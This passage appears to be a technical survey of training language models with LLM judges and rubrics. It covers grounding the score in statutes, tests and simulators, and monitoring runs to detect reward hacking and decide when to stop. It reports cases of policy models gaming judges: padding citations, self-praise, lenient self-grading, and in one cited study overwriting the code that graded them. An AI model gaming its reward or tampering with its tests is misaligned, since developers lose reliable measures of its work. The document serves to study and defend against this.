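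Sharing weights creates another problem, which Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, a study from Cohere, examined on tasks with explicit instructions. The reward that training tries to raise can be written as:

expected reward = Σ π(y) · ρ(y)

The sum runs over possible responses y, where π(y) is the probability that the policy model writes y and ρ(y) is the grade y receives. A fixed judge's grades don't change, so the reward can rise only if the policy model makes responses with better grades more likely. When the same weights both write and grade the responses, the reward can also rise because the grading becomes more lenient. The shared model is also likely to be overconfident about the kinds of responses it produces most easily.

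Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge avoided this decline but didn't improve the score, which was 73.8% after 200 steps.

Dash and colleagues then stabilized self-grading with labeled examples, recent responses, repeated votes and a penalty for approving parts of failed responses. The score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Training with separate, stronger judges reached up to 85.0% in a longer run. Self-grading can therefore work, but it still seems weaker when a better judge is available.

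Some methods reward agreement among a model's own answers instead of having those answers graded. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) lists several studies in which this training pushed the model toward the answer it initially favored, whether or not that answer was right.

### Would a stronger judge prevent this?

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, the strongest judges that policy models fooled in these experiments, date from 2025, and much better judges now exist. A better judge accepts fewer errors, so the policy model is rewarded for them less often. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of false credits grew during training with a weak judge but not with a strong one.

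Errors that are too rare to matter in a small training run can matter in a large one. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the original policy model produced the known errors in about one of every 9,200 responses, too rarely to matter in a run of 300 steps. At the same rate, a run the size of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with about 5.3 million outputs, would contain about 580 such responses. If the judge accepted most of them, the number of rewarded errors would be in the range that preceded exploitation in the small runs. This comparison is rough, because rewards spread over 10,000 steps may not build on each other in the same way. Even so, a test on a few thousand drafts could easily miss an error that would appear in a long run.

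A stronger policy model is also harder to judge, because it can write more persuasive arguments and produce a wider range of outputs, including some that none of these studies tested for. Instructions to the judge offer limited protection. *Gaming the Judge* found that warnings about misleading reasoning reduced false approvals but did not eliminate them.

Several policy models improved substantially before the decline began, and some never exploited a judge with known weaknesses, so the experiments don't show that every run ends in a loop. For frontier models, it is still an open question how much real improvement a better judge allows before exploitation starts.

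### What carries over to architecture and policy drafts

None of these experiments trained a model on system designs or draft laws, so applying their results to the two examples takes some inference. The crudest exploits should be the easiest to stop. A gate that requires a diagram, a cost list and a recovery section would reject a refusal or an empty answer, and anyone who read a few drafts would notice that the policy model had stopped attempting the task.

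An unsupported capacity argument would pass those gates and looks like ordinary engineering prose. It probably doesn't need seeding either, because people and language models often make such claims in normal drafts. If 2% of drafts contain the argument and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it already has the same exposure as error A.

The result about hard prompts suggests looking first at the requirements that the policy model finds hardest, because the judge's false credit rate matters most for those. Most drafts will include a second data center, so a false credit for that criterion changes few rankings. Few drafts will have a recovery plan that prevents double charges. If the judge credits one unsound plan in a group where the other seven fail, that draft gets an advantage of about 2.5 on this criterion. With several criteria in the score, the effect will be smaller but in the same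 direction.

The rental rule is probably more vulnerable than the payments system. An engineer can check a claim about the payments system's capacity by asking for the number of servers and the peak load. A draft about the rental rule might claim that registration will discourage investors from buying apartments, and give a plausible explanation. Nothing the judge can observe during training would contradict that claim, so it can earn the same score throughout the run whether or not it is true.

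## Tying the score to evidence outside the text

A judge that sees only a draft often can't distinguish a true claim from a plausible one. Grounding makes the score depend on something the policy model can't write, such as a statute, a measurement or a simulation. Even a little grounding can help. In Rentschler and Roberts's self-grading experiments, a few true answers prevented the collapse.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks running code and physical experiments as the hardest checks to game, followed by citation checks, with learned judges last. The most reliable checks also tend to be the narrowest. A load test can show that a payments system is fast enough, but no comparable test exists for whether a housing rule is fair.

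### Evidence that only the judge sees

The simplest way to ground a judge is to put a document in its prompt. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) gave each task a question, a source passage and a rubric. The policy model answers from the question alone. The judge receives all three along with the answer, and can give partial points for a criterion. The reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earns.

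A language model wrote about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on held-out questions. The original model scored 26.1% of the available points, a version fine-tuned on question-answer pairs scored 41.8%, and the GRPO model scored 71.7%.

GPT-OSS-20B produced both the training scores and these results, so part of the gain could come from exploiting its mistakes. On tests with fixed answers, which avoid that problem, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K. However, GPQA offers four choices per question, so the original model did no better than guessing. The study also used a single training run and included no comparison with a judge that didn't see the passage, so it can't show how much the passage contributed.

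When the passage is hidden from the policy model, the reward doesn't discourage guessing. All the weights are positive or zero, so on a criterion that requires a specific figure, a wrong figure and a missing one can both earn 0. A penalty for claims that the passage contradicts would make a wrong figure score lower than a missing one.

The judge can also make errors when its document is incomplete. Bhattarai and colleagues cut off passages at 50,000 characters but didn't test what happens when the missing part matters. Suppose the judge's file on the rental rule omits a recent amendment that lets cities fine booking platforms. A strict judge would reject a draft that correctly relies on this power, and training would discourage the policy model from relying on it. A lenient judge would accept the draft, but it would also accept drafts that rely on powers that don't exist.

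The judge can instead choose among three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not covered. If claims that the file doesn't cover earn credit, the policy model can raise its score by basing its arguments on laws outside the file. It is safer to give such claims no credit and record them. When many drafts make the same uncovered claim, either the file is missing something or the policy model has found an exploit, and a person should find out which.

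The evidence needs to be hidden from the model only if it contains the answer. A model drafting a housing rule should have the statutes, as a city lawyer would, but it shouldn't be able to change the judge's copy.

### Checking citations

A judge can also check a draft against the sources it cites. For the citation part of DR Tulu's reward, Shao and colleagues split each answer into claims and collect the text that each claim cites. A judge gives the claim 1 if that text fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does. A program separately computes the share of cited sources that are among the texts the model retrieved.

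*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts this scheme and also has the judge assess whether the cited text contains key information relevant to the claim. *Thomson* (2026) checks each claim only against citations in its own paragraph, so a long list of sources at the end of a report can't support every claim in it.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which offers the best evidence on legal citations, rewards an answer by the fraction of its statute citations that are real. For each cited statute, the check finds the official text closest to the quoted content. The citation counts as real if the name and number match and the quoted words appear in that text.

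| Training | Real citations (reward) | Score for applying the law | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Citation reward throughout | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| Citation reward dropped when it stops helping | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the reward active throughout training, the policy model learned to repeat real citations. An answer with one real statute and one invented one gets a reward of 0.5. Citing the real statute nine more times raises the reward to 10/11, or 0.91, even though the invented one remains. By a rough estimate, the average answer had 1.5 false citations before this training. Adding only real citations until the average total reached 12.46 would raise the reward to about 0.88, so diluting the false citations could explain most of the increase.

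The version in the last row drops the citation reward once the score on a separate set of legal tasks stops improving, then returns to the best earlier copy of the model. It works well here, but it relies on tasks with known answers, and there is no known answer for a draft housing rule. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which covers a different legal reward, recommends counting only citations that appear in a case-law database, which removes the reward for inventing cases but not for repeating real ones.

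A better approach is to score each claim that needs support. If the rental rule needs four legal powers, a draft can earn credit once for each power that a real statute grants, so extra citations don't raise the score. A judge still has to decide whether the statute grants the power, and can get that wrong.

### Inspecting a repository or running tests

For software, the judge can examine the code that a change must fit into. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 search each code repository and write a rubric. The rubric covers whether a change stays within scope, meets the request, avoids cheating such as weakening the tests, and should behave correctly when it runs. GPT-5 then graded each change against the rubric without running any code.

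Two models wrote 16 changes for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and each method picked the change it rated highest. The table gives the percentage of picks that passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| How the method picks a change | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests that an agent wrote | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own solution | 35.0 | 49.6 |
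| A judge that reads only the issue and the change | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric from the repository | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

When the same model wrote rubrics without seeing the repository, scores were 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-Coder. Seeing the code therefore helped, but for Qwen3-Coder most of the advantage over the plain judge came from having a rubric at all.

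Running the agent's own tests did worse than reading the code, apparently because many of the tests didn't run properly or didn't fail on bad changes. An execution check is only as good as its test, so this result need not contradict the ranking in *Autonomous Research Agents*. The tests also cost more, about $0.52 per issue compared with $0.29 for the rubrics. Combining tests and rubrics worked better than using either alone.

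Some rubrics marked changes down for poor reasons. Among changes that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, such as those that caught a missed root cause, and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. Raghavendra and colleagues also used the rubrics only to choose among 16 finished changes, which gives far less opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes than thousands of training steps would. They leave reward hacking to future work.

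In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent decides which check each prompt needs, then reuses one from a library, downloads a specialized reward model, or writes and runs a program. Training with this reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on mathematics, code, translation and chat from 37.8 to 41.7, compared with 39.9 when GPT-5 judged everything. The model gained 13.1 points on school-level mathematics but lost 1.9 on chat. The method helps most where a program can do the checking, so it offers less to open-ended work.

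The policy model must not be able to change the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which models could overwrite the code that graded them. Two of eight models learned to exploit this through reinforcement learning alone, and hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts.

### Keeping validity, completion and presentation apart

Evidence about one quality shouldn't earn credit for another. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* applies this to small web applications, which can look finished even if their buttons do nothing. The reward has levels:

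| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable page, or errors in the source code | 0 |
| Valid code that would fail when run | 0.1 |
| Code that should run | 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P), which is always above 0.2 |

P is the sum of the penalties for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. A missing core feature adds 0.35 to P, a missing rule of behavior 0.25 and a missing visual effect 0.15. Partial faults add less. An application that lacks one core feature therefore gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72. An application that can't run gets 0.1 at most, however polished it looks.

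The separation isn't complete, because penalties add up within the top level. An application that has every core feature but lacks three visual effects has a P of 0.45 and scores 0.64, less than the one missing a core feature. A developer who wants working features to come first would need another level, or a cap on the total penalty for presentation.

Before training, the model passed 26.9% of the tasks on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive applications. Training with a reward of 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise barely changed this (27.0%), while the graded reward raised it to 33.0%. The judge also identified the lines of code behind each fault, and giving those lines more weight in below-average applications during training raised the pass rate to 41.3%. No experiment compared the graded reward with one that combines the same qualities into a single grade, so the gain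 is clearer evidence for partial credit than for scoring each quality separately.

The largest weakness is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, predicts the application's behavior from its code and never opens it in a browser. A function that looks correct but fails when someone clicks a button can therefore still earn credit. A payments judge that only reads a recovery plan and predicts the outcome has the same weakness.

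### Scoring what happens afterward

Advice often looks best before anyone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants using ratings that an evaluator gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television that a customer bought had the required resolution. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are:

immediate rating = Σ b(s | y) · U(s, a)

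rating in hindsight = Σ P(s) · U(s, a)

Here s is a possible state of the world, a is what the customer does after reading the assistant's answer y, and U is how well that turns out. In the immediate rating, b(s | y) is the evaluator's belief after reading the answer, so a false answer can raise the rating. The simulator's probability P(s) doesn't depend on the answer, because the simulator isn't given it.

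Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the feature a customer needs. Buying a suitable television is worth +1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. An assistant that falsely promises the feature raises the evaluator's belief to 90%, so the immediate rating is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the evaluator rates the same answer in hindsight, after seeing a simulated outcome, the expected rating is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest assistant persuades the customer to buy nothing and gets 0 either way. The false promise therefore scores higher than honesty when rated immediately but lower in hindsight. It would still score lower in hindsight if the simulator wrongly put the chance at 40%, since its expected rating would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

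Liang and colleagues used language models for the ratings in training, then tested the assistants on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

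People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have missed the difference.

The shopping task is unusually easy to simulate because a table of product features determines whether the purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A housing rule's effects depend on such chains. The simulation must also include the rule's provisions, because it tests them. Leaving out the draft's arguments keeps them from influencing the simulator, but the policy model can still choose provisions that exploit the simulator's errors.

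### Checking three drafts of the rental rule

The following example, with invented figures, combines these checks. A city has 2,000 apartments that investors rent out for short stays and 600 residents who rent out a spare room. The policy model writes three drafts. Draft A is the most fluent and exempts residents, but anyone who registers an address counts as a resident. Draft B also exempts residents and requires proof that they live there for most of the year. Draft C applies the same limit to everyone.

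**Statutes.** The rule needs legal authority to require registration, cap the number of nights, impose fines and obtain data from booking platforms. A program looks up the statute cited for each power, and a judge reads the text to see whether it grants that power. Each power that is supported earns 10 points. Draft A gets 20 out of 40 because the statutes it cites support registration and fines, but the section it cites for the cap doesn't exist and the one for booking data applies only to hotels. Drafts B and C get 40.

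**Cost.** Under draft A, four inspectors at $90,000 each would inspect all 2,600 rentals twice a year, and a $200 registration fee would cover the cost. City records show that an inspector completes 520 inspections a year, so 5,200 inspections take ten inspectors and $900,000. The fee raises $520,000, so the draft's claimed surplus of $160,000 is really a shortfall of $380,000. The real shortfall would be larger, because apartments that return to long-term tenants stop paying the fee. Draft A gets none of the 20 points. The estimates in drafts B and C are correct.

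**Housing.** A simple simulation assumes that a long-term tenant pays $21,600 a year and that investors' profits from short stays are spread evenly between $100 and $300 a night. An investor switches to long-term tenants if the capped profit is lower than that rent. Under draft A's cap of 90 nights, everyone who earns less than $240 a night switches, which is 70% of investors. The city runs the simulation under two assumptions about evasion:

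| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on nights | 90 | 120 | 60 |
| Apartments returned if no investor claims to be a resident | 1,400 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Apartments returned if half of investors register an address to claim the exemption | 700 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Residents with a spare room who face the cap | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Draft A looks much better than draft B only if investors don't use the loophole. The city counts the lower of each draft's two results, so no draft gains by depending on the more favorable assumption.

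Draft C returns the most apartments, 2,000, but restricts 600 residents whom the council wanted to protect. Simulation can't settle whether that is worth it, so the council has to say how many returned apartments would justify restricting one resident, perhaps after hearing from a panel of tenants and owners. If it says three, Draft C's result is 2,000 − 3 × 600 = 200 apartments. Each 100 apartments earn one point, up to 20 points.

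The next table compares these points with those from a judge that read only the drafts. Clarity keeps the judge's score.

| Criterion | A, text only | A, checked | B, text only | B, checked | C, text only | C, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers (40) | 38 | 20 | 32 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Cost (20) | 18 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Effect on housing (20) | 18 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| Clarity (20) | 19 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
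| Total | 93 | 46 | 75 | 82 | 72 | 77 |

Draft A falls from first place to last. If these drafts formed a GRPO group, Draft A's advantage would change from +1.40 to −1.40, so the update would make that draft less likely instead of more likely.

The score still depends partly on a judge model, which has to read each draft and extract details for the simulation, such as what the cap is and whether registering an address is enough to claim the exemption. If the judge misses the loophole, draft A gets 14 points for housing instead of 7. But these questions are narrower than whether the rule will work, and a city lawyer can spot-check the answers.

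### The same approach for the payments architecture

The payments architecture allows stronger checks, because software can imitate or run many of its parts:

- **Load model.** For a single queue with random arrivals, the average time in the system is about 1/(capacity − load). A ledger that can record 1,000 payments a second takes 10 milliseconds on average at 900 a second, and 50 at 980. If the second data center can handle only 800, then at 900 a second its backlog grows by 100 payments every second. This exposes the claim that two sites of the same design must have the same capacity.
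- **Cost calculation.** A program multiplies the servers, storage and data transfers in the design by the provider's current prices. It takes the quantities from the load model, so a draft can't save money by assuming less traffic.
- **Failure test.** A small prototype processes test payments while a program shuts down one site at random moments. The program then compares the ledger with the card gateway's records and counts lost and duplicate payments. Even 300 shutdowns without an error rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

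Scoring a system this way can be affordable. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to write and improve algorithms for ten computer-systems problems, mostly scoring them in simulators. Each search took at most eight hours and cost at most $30, and most found solutions that matched or beat the best human-designed ones. These searches improved programs without training the language model, and each problem had a clear measure of performance. Building a prototype for every draft in a training run would cost much more, so a developer might run the failure test on only a sample of drafts.

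### Simulators have loopholes too

A policy model can exploit any simplification in a simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simulator bugs that let a model discover impossible behavior, and recommends recording real performance separately from the reward. Even a simulator without bugs omits details of the real system. In one problem Cheng and colleagues studied, a new scheduling algorithm cut the total time for a batch of database transactions by 60%, but in a simulator where every operation takes equally long. The gain might be different on a real database.

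The rental simulation has an obvious loophole. Because no investor earns more than $300 a night, every cap of 72 nights or fewer returns all 2,000 apartments. The policy model could learn to write "72 nights" in every draft, even though the number comes from the simulation's assumptions and isn't evidence about the city. It could also propose a total ban, because the simulation ignores owners who would sell or leave their apartments empty.

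Varying the rents, profits and evasion rates from prompt to prompt would remove the exact threshold. Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend testing on varied workloads, and they also limit which parts of the code a model can edit. A second simulation that training never uses can serve as a reference. These measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, since both simulations may omit the same thing. Unlike a judge's assumptions, a simulator's are written down, so an expert can find the faulty one and change it.

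### Real results come too late

A training step can't wait two years to see what happens to rents, but old results can help before training starts. If other cities have adopted rental caps, a developer can enter their rules into the simulation and check whether it predicts which ones returned more apartments. A simulation that fails this test shouldn't supply a reward. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because few cities will have good data and their housing markets differ.

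Results from the city's own rule can improve the next training run. If the developer assumed that half of investors would register an address and 70% do, the developer can correct the assumption. Some results for the payments system arrive quickly, since a prototype can fail within minutes, but the two-year bill and the rare failures still come too late to use.

### Evidence can't choose the goals

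The ranking of drafts B and C depends on the council's decision that restricting one resident is as bad as losing three apartments. If it had chosen one apartment instead, draft C would earn 14 points for housing and win 89 to 82. The ranking changes at about 2.2 apartments per resident, and data on rents cannot show whether the right number is higher or lower.

Evidence narrows the disagreement. Before the checks, supporters of draft A could say that it protected both tenants and residents. Afterward, the council can see that A lacks two of the powers it needs, which leaves B and C. People can choose between those two more reliably from a table of outcomes than from the drafts themselves, where the better writing might sway them.

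A panel can't rate every draft in a training run, but it can compare a few dozen pairs of outcomes in advance, and a developer can estimate the weight from the panel's choices. That weight will depend on who sits on the panel. If the council can't agree on a weight, the developer can leave the trade-off out of the reward, train on the other criteria, and give the council several finished drafts to choose from.

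## Watching a training run and deciding when to stop

Even a grounded score depends partly on a judge, which the policy model can start to exploit at any point in the run. Developers therefore save copies of the policy model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and decide afterward which one to keep.

### Why the training score can't show when to stop

Training changes the policy model in whatever way raises the training score, so that score usually keeps rising after the model's work has stopped improving. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training score peaked at the last check or the one before it, so a developer who waited for it to fall would have trained to the end.

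*Rubric Dropout* measured how far the training judge's scores can diverge from a stronger judge's. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science prompts, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

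How the gap between two judges' scores changes during training is more informative than its size at one checkpoint. A gap at one checkpoint may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. *MetaRubric* (2026) found the same divergence on HealthBench and traced part of it to judges that marked criteria as met when the required content was missing entirely.

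### A procedure for the run

1. Set aside a few hundred test prompts before training, and use the same ones at every check. If the scores of single drafts have a standard deviation of 0.25, an average over 300 drafts has a standard error of about 0.014. With 30 drafts it would be 0.046, which could easily hide a small decline.
2. Choose reference judges from other model families than the training judge, and have at least one of them grade without the rubric, since it may notice faults that the rubric omits. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two such judges, which saw a reference answer but no rubric. Recruit a few human graders as well.
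3. Record the training score and the reference scores at fixed intervals, such as every 25 steps. Keep the scores for each criterion too, since drafts of the rental rule might gain points for better citations while their definitions become easier to evade.
4. Read some of the highest-scoring drafts at every check, next to drafts from earlier checkpoints.
5. Write down the stopping rule before the run starts. Once the training score is at a record high, it is tempting to explain away a falling reference score.

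Some of the monitoring work can start before the training run. Measuring each known error's exposure suggests what to look for, and *SimHack* (2026) predicts when detectable hacking will begin, with a median error of 11.3%.

### Dating the start of hacking

To test whether monitoring works, researchers need runs in which they know when the hacking began. In an ordinary run, nobody can observe true quality directly, and the judge has many weaknesses at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with CHERRL, a training setup that adds one known bias to a judge:

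J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

J_unbiased is the score from an ordinary judge. A second judge checks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The policy model trains on J_biased, which adds a bonus of α to J_unbiased when b is 1, while J_unbiased serves as the reference score. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. A payments draft with a J_unbiased of 0.5 would therefore get 1.0 if it included self-praise, which is higher than the 0.8 for a better draft without it.

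The average difference between the two scores equals α times the share of outputs with the feature, so a difference of 0.1 means 20% of outputs have it. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the first step where this difference passed a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring outputs. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of prompts with explicit instructions, testing four biases on each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings:

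| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
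| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy model never exploited the bias toward a friendly tone on VerInstruct or toward a fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect these features were too rare in those two cases for the model to discover them in time.

The odds ratio in the last column helps explain the order. It compares how often good outputs (those with an unbiased score above 0.5) and poor outputs contained the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. If 20% of good outputs and 30% of poor ones contain a feature, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7) = 0.58. Within each dataset, the policy model exploited features with higher ratios earlier, probably because training reinforces a feature along with the good work it accompanies, so the feature spreads faster. For the payments architecture, the first exploit may therefore look like competent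 engineering, such as a confident paragraph about capacity.

Six runs are few, and the ratio doesn't account for everything. The fixed layout also spread unusually slowly after hacking began. The model produced it in only 66% of attempts even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage was clear on the task the model had trained for. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the bias toward self-praise. Such damage can fail to show up on a general benchmark. The self-praising model trained on VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, another instruction-following test, but its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5.

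### Finding the start from the training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the unbiased scores or the chosen bias. The agent compares early outputs with late ones to identify a feature the policy model may be exploiting. It then counts how often that feature appears at different steps to narrow down when it began to spread.

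The agent detected the hacking in all six runs, for about $0.05 per run. Its estimates of when the hacking started were off by a total of 120 steps. The run with the fixed layout accounted for 82 of those steps, though its estimate still fell within the range in the table. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step separately missed three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. A single answer that ends with a friendly offer of more help looks normal, so the problem is visible only when most answers end that way and earlier ones didn't.

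This test is easier than real monitoring. The agent read the logs of finished runs, so it could compare earlier outputs with later ones. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features also left obvious traces in wording or layout, unlike a false but ordinary-sounding claim about a data center.

A person can use the same method by finding a suspicious feature in the late high-scoring drafts, counting it at widely spaced checkpoints, and reading more closely where the count starts to rise. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough. An early version of the agent did mostly that in one run and dated the start to step 631 instead of 116.

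Once someone knows what to look for, a simple keyword search can reveal problems in a training run. In one science run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a search at step 600 flagged 75.2% of responses for language such as claims that they met the rubric. When the same judge regraded those responses with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the run's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

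### A signal from the policy model's own probabilities

Reference judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs none, the self-internalization gap. At each check, the policy model receives 300 test prompts with the rubric added to its instructions and writes ten answers to each. A program then computes how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

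Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token of one answer. The gap is normally negative, and a value near zero means that the model would write much the same answers without seeing the rubric. The following figures are invented:

| Checkpoint | ℓ with rubric | ℓ without rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.60 | −0.95 | −0.35 |
| Middle | −0.62 | −0.75 | −0.13 |
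| Late | −0.66 | −0.88 | −0.22 |

At the early checkpoint, a typical token is e^−0.35, or 70%, as likely without the rubric as with it. The ratio rises to 88% at the middle checkpoint and falls back to 80% at the late one. The developer would keep the middle checkpoint, where the gap is closest to zero.

The measure works only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good and stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this for the two runs with the weak judge. In medicine, the reference panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, far above any score the policy model achieved without seeing the rubric.

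Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the reference score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the position of the peak is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. With the weak medical judge and policy models of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training score's peak.

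The gap doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept moving toward zero until the end, so it gave no reason to stop. Yet graders without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. The gap also requires a written rubric, so it doesn't apply to a judge that only compares drafts in pairs.

### Hiding part of the rubric

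*Rubric Dropout* tries to slow the hacking itself. At each training step, it hides a random share of the criteria for each prompt and computes the score from the rest:

R = Σ m_k · w_k · s_k / Σ m_k · w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, s_k is the judge's verdict on it, and m_k is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it is hidden. All drafts in a group are scored on the same criteria. Otherwise, one draft could win just because its hardest criterion was hidden.

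Hiding criteria makes the reward vary more for a draft that relies on a single criterion than for one that relies on several. Suppose two payments drafts are both 4 points above their group's average. The first draft's lead comes from one criterion worth 4 points, and the second's comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points. But the first draft's lead is either 0 or 4, a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an unproven intuition for why the method might work.

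The researchers recorded Sonnet's score, its distance from the training judge's score, and the share of criteria that received false credit. They also tracked the training score under the full rubric to check that the method wasn't merely slowing learning. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Prompts | Criteria hidden | Best reference score | Late reference score | Late gap between judges | Late false credits |
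|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% |

Dropout, which hides some of the criteria, barely changes the best score in medicine and changes it by about two points in science. It helps mainly after the peak, when the run without dropout declines faster. It therefore does little for a developer who already stops near the peak, but it reduces the loss for one who can't tell where the peak is and stops late. Developers still need a stopping rule, because even with half the criteria hidden, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly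 worse than hiding none.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, they are all hidden only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together, and in the reported comparisons it raised late reference scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from single runs, and chance may explain some of the smaller gains. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria hidden, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The seven-point gain on science is more convincing than the gains in medicine.

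The training rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria. The method always kept at least three, so it could hide only one from the four-criterion payments rubric used earlier. A developer should also keep gates in force at every step. Otherwise, a draft that allows double charging could earn full marks at a step where that criterion is hidden.

### Setting the stopping rule

A simple rule is to stop once the reference score has fallen at k consecutive checks, and keep the best checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on simulated training curves, some of which peaked and declined while others kept improving. With k = 2, the rule stopped 93 runs, 98% of which were declining, and it missed only 1% of the declining runs. With k = 1, it stopped 127 runs, which risks more false alarms. With k = 4, it stopped only two.

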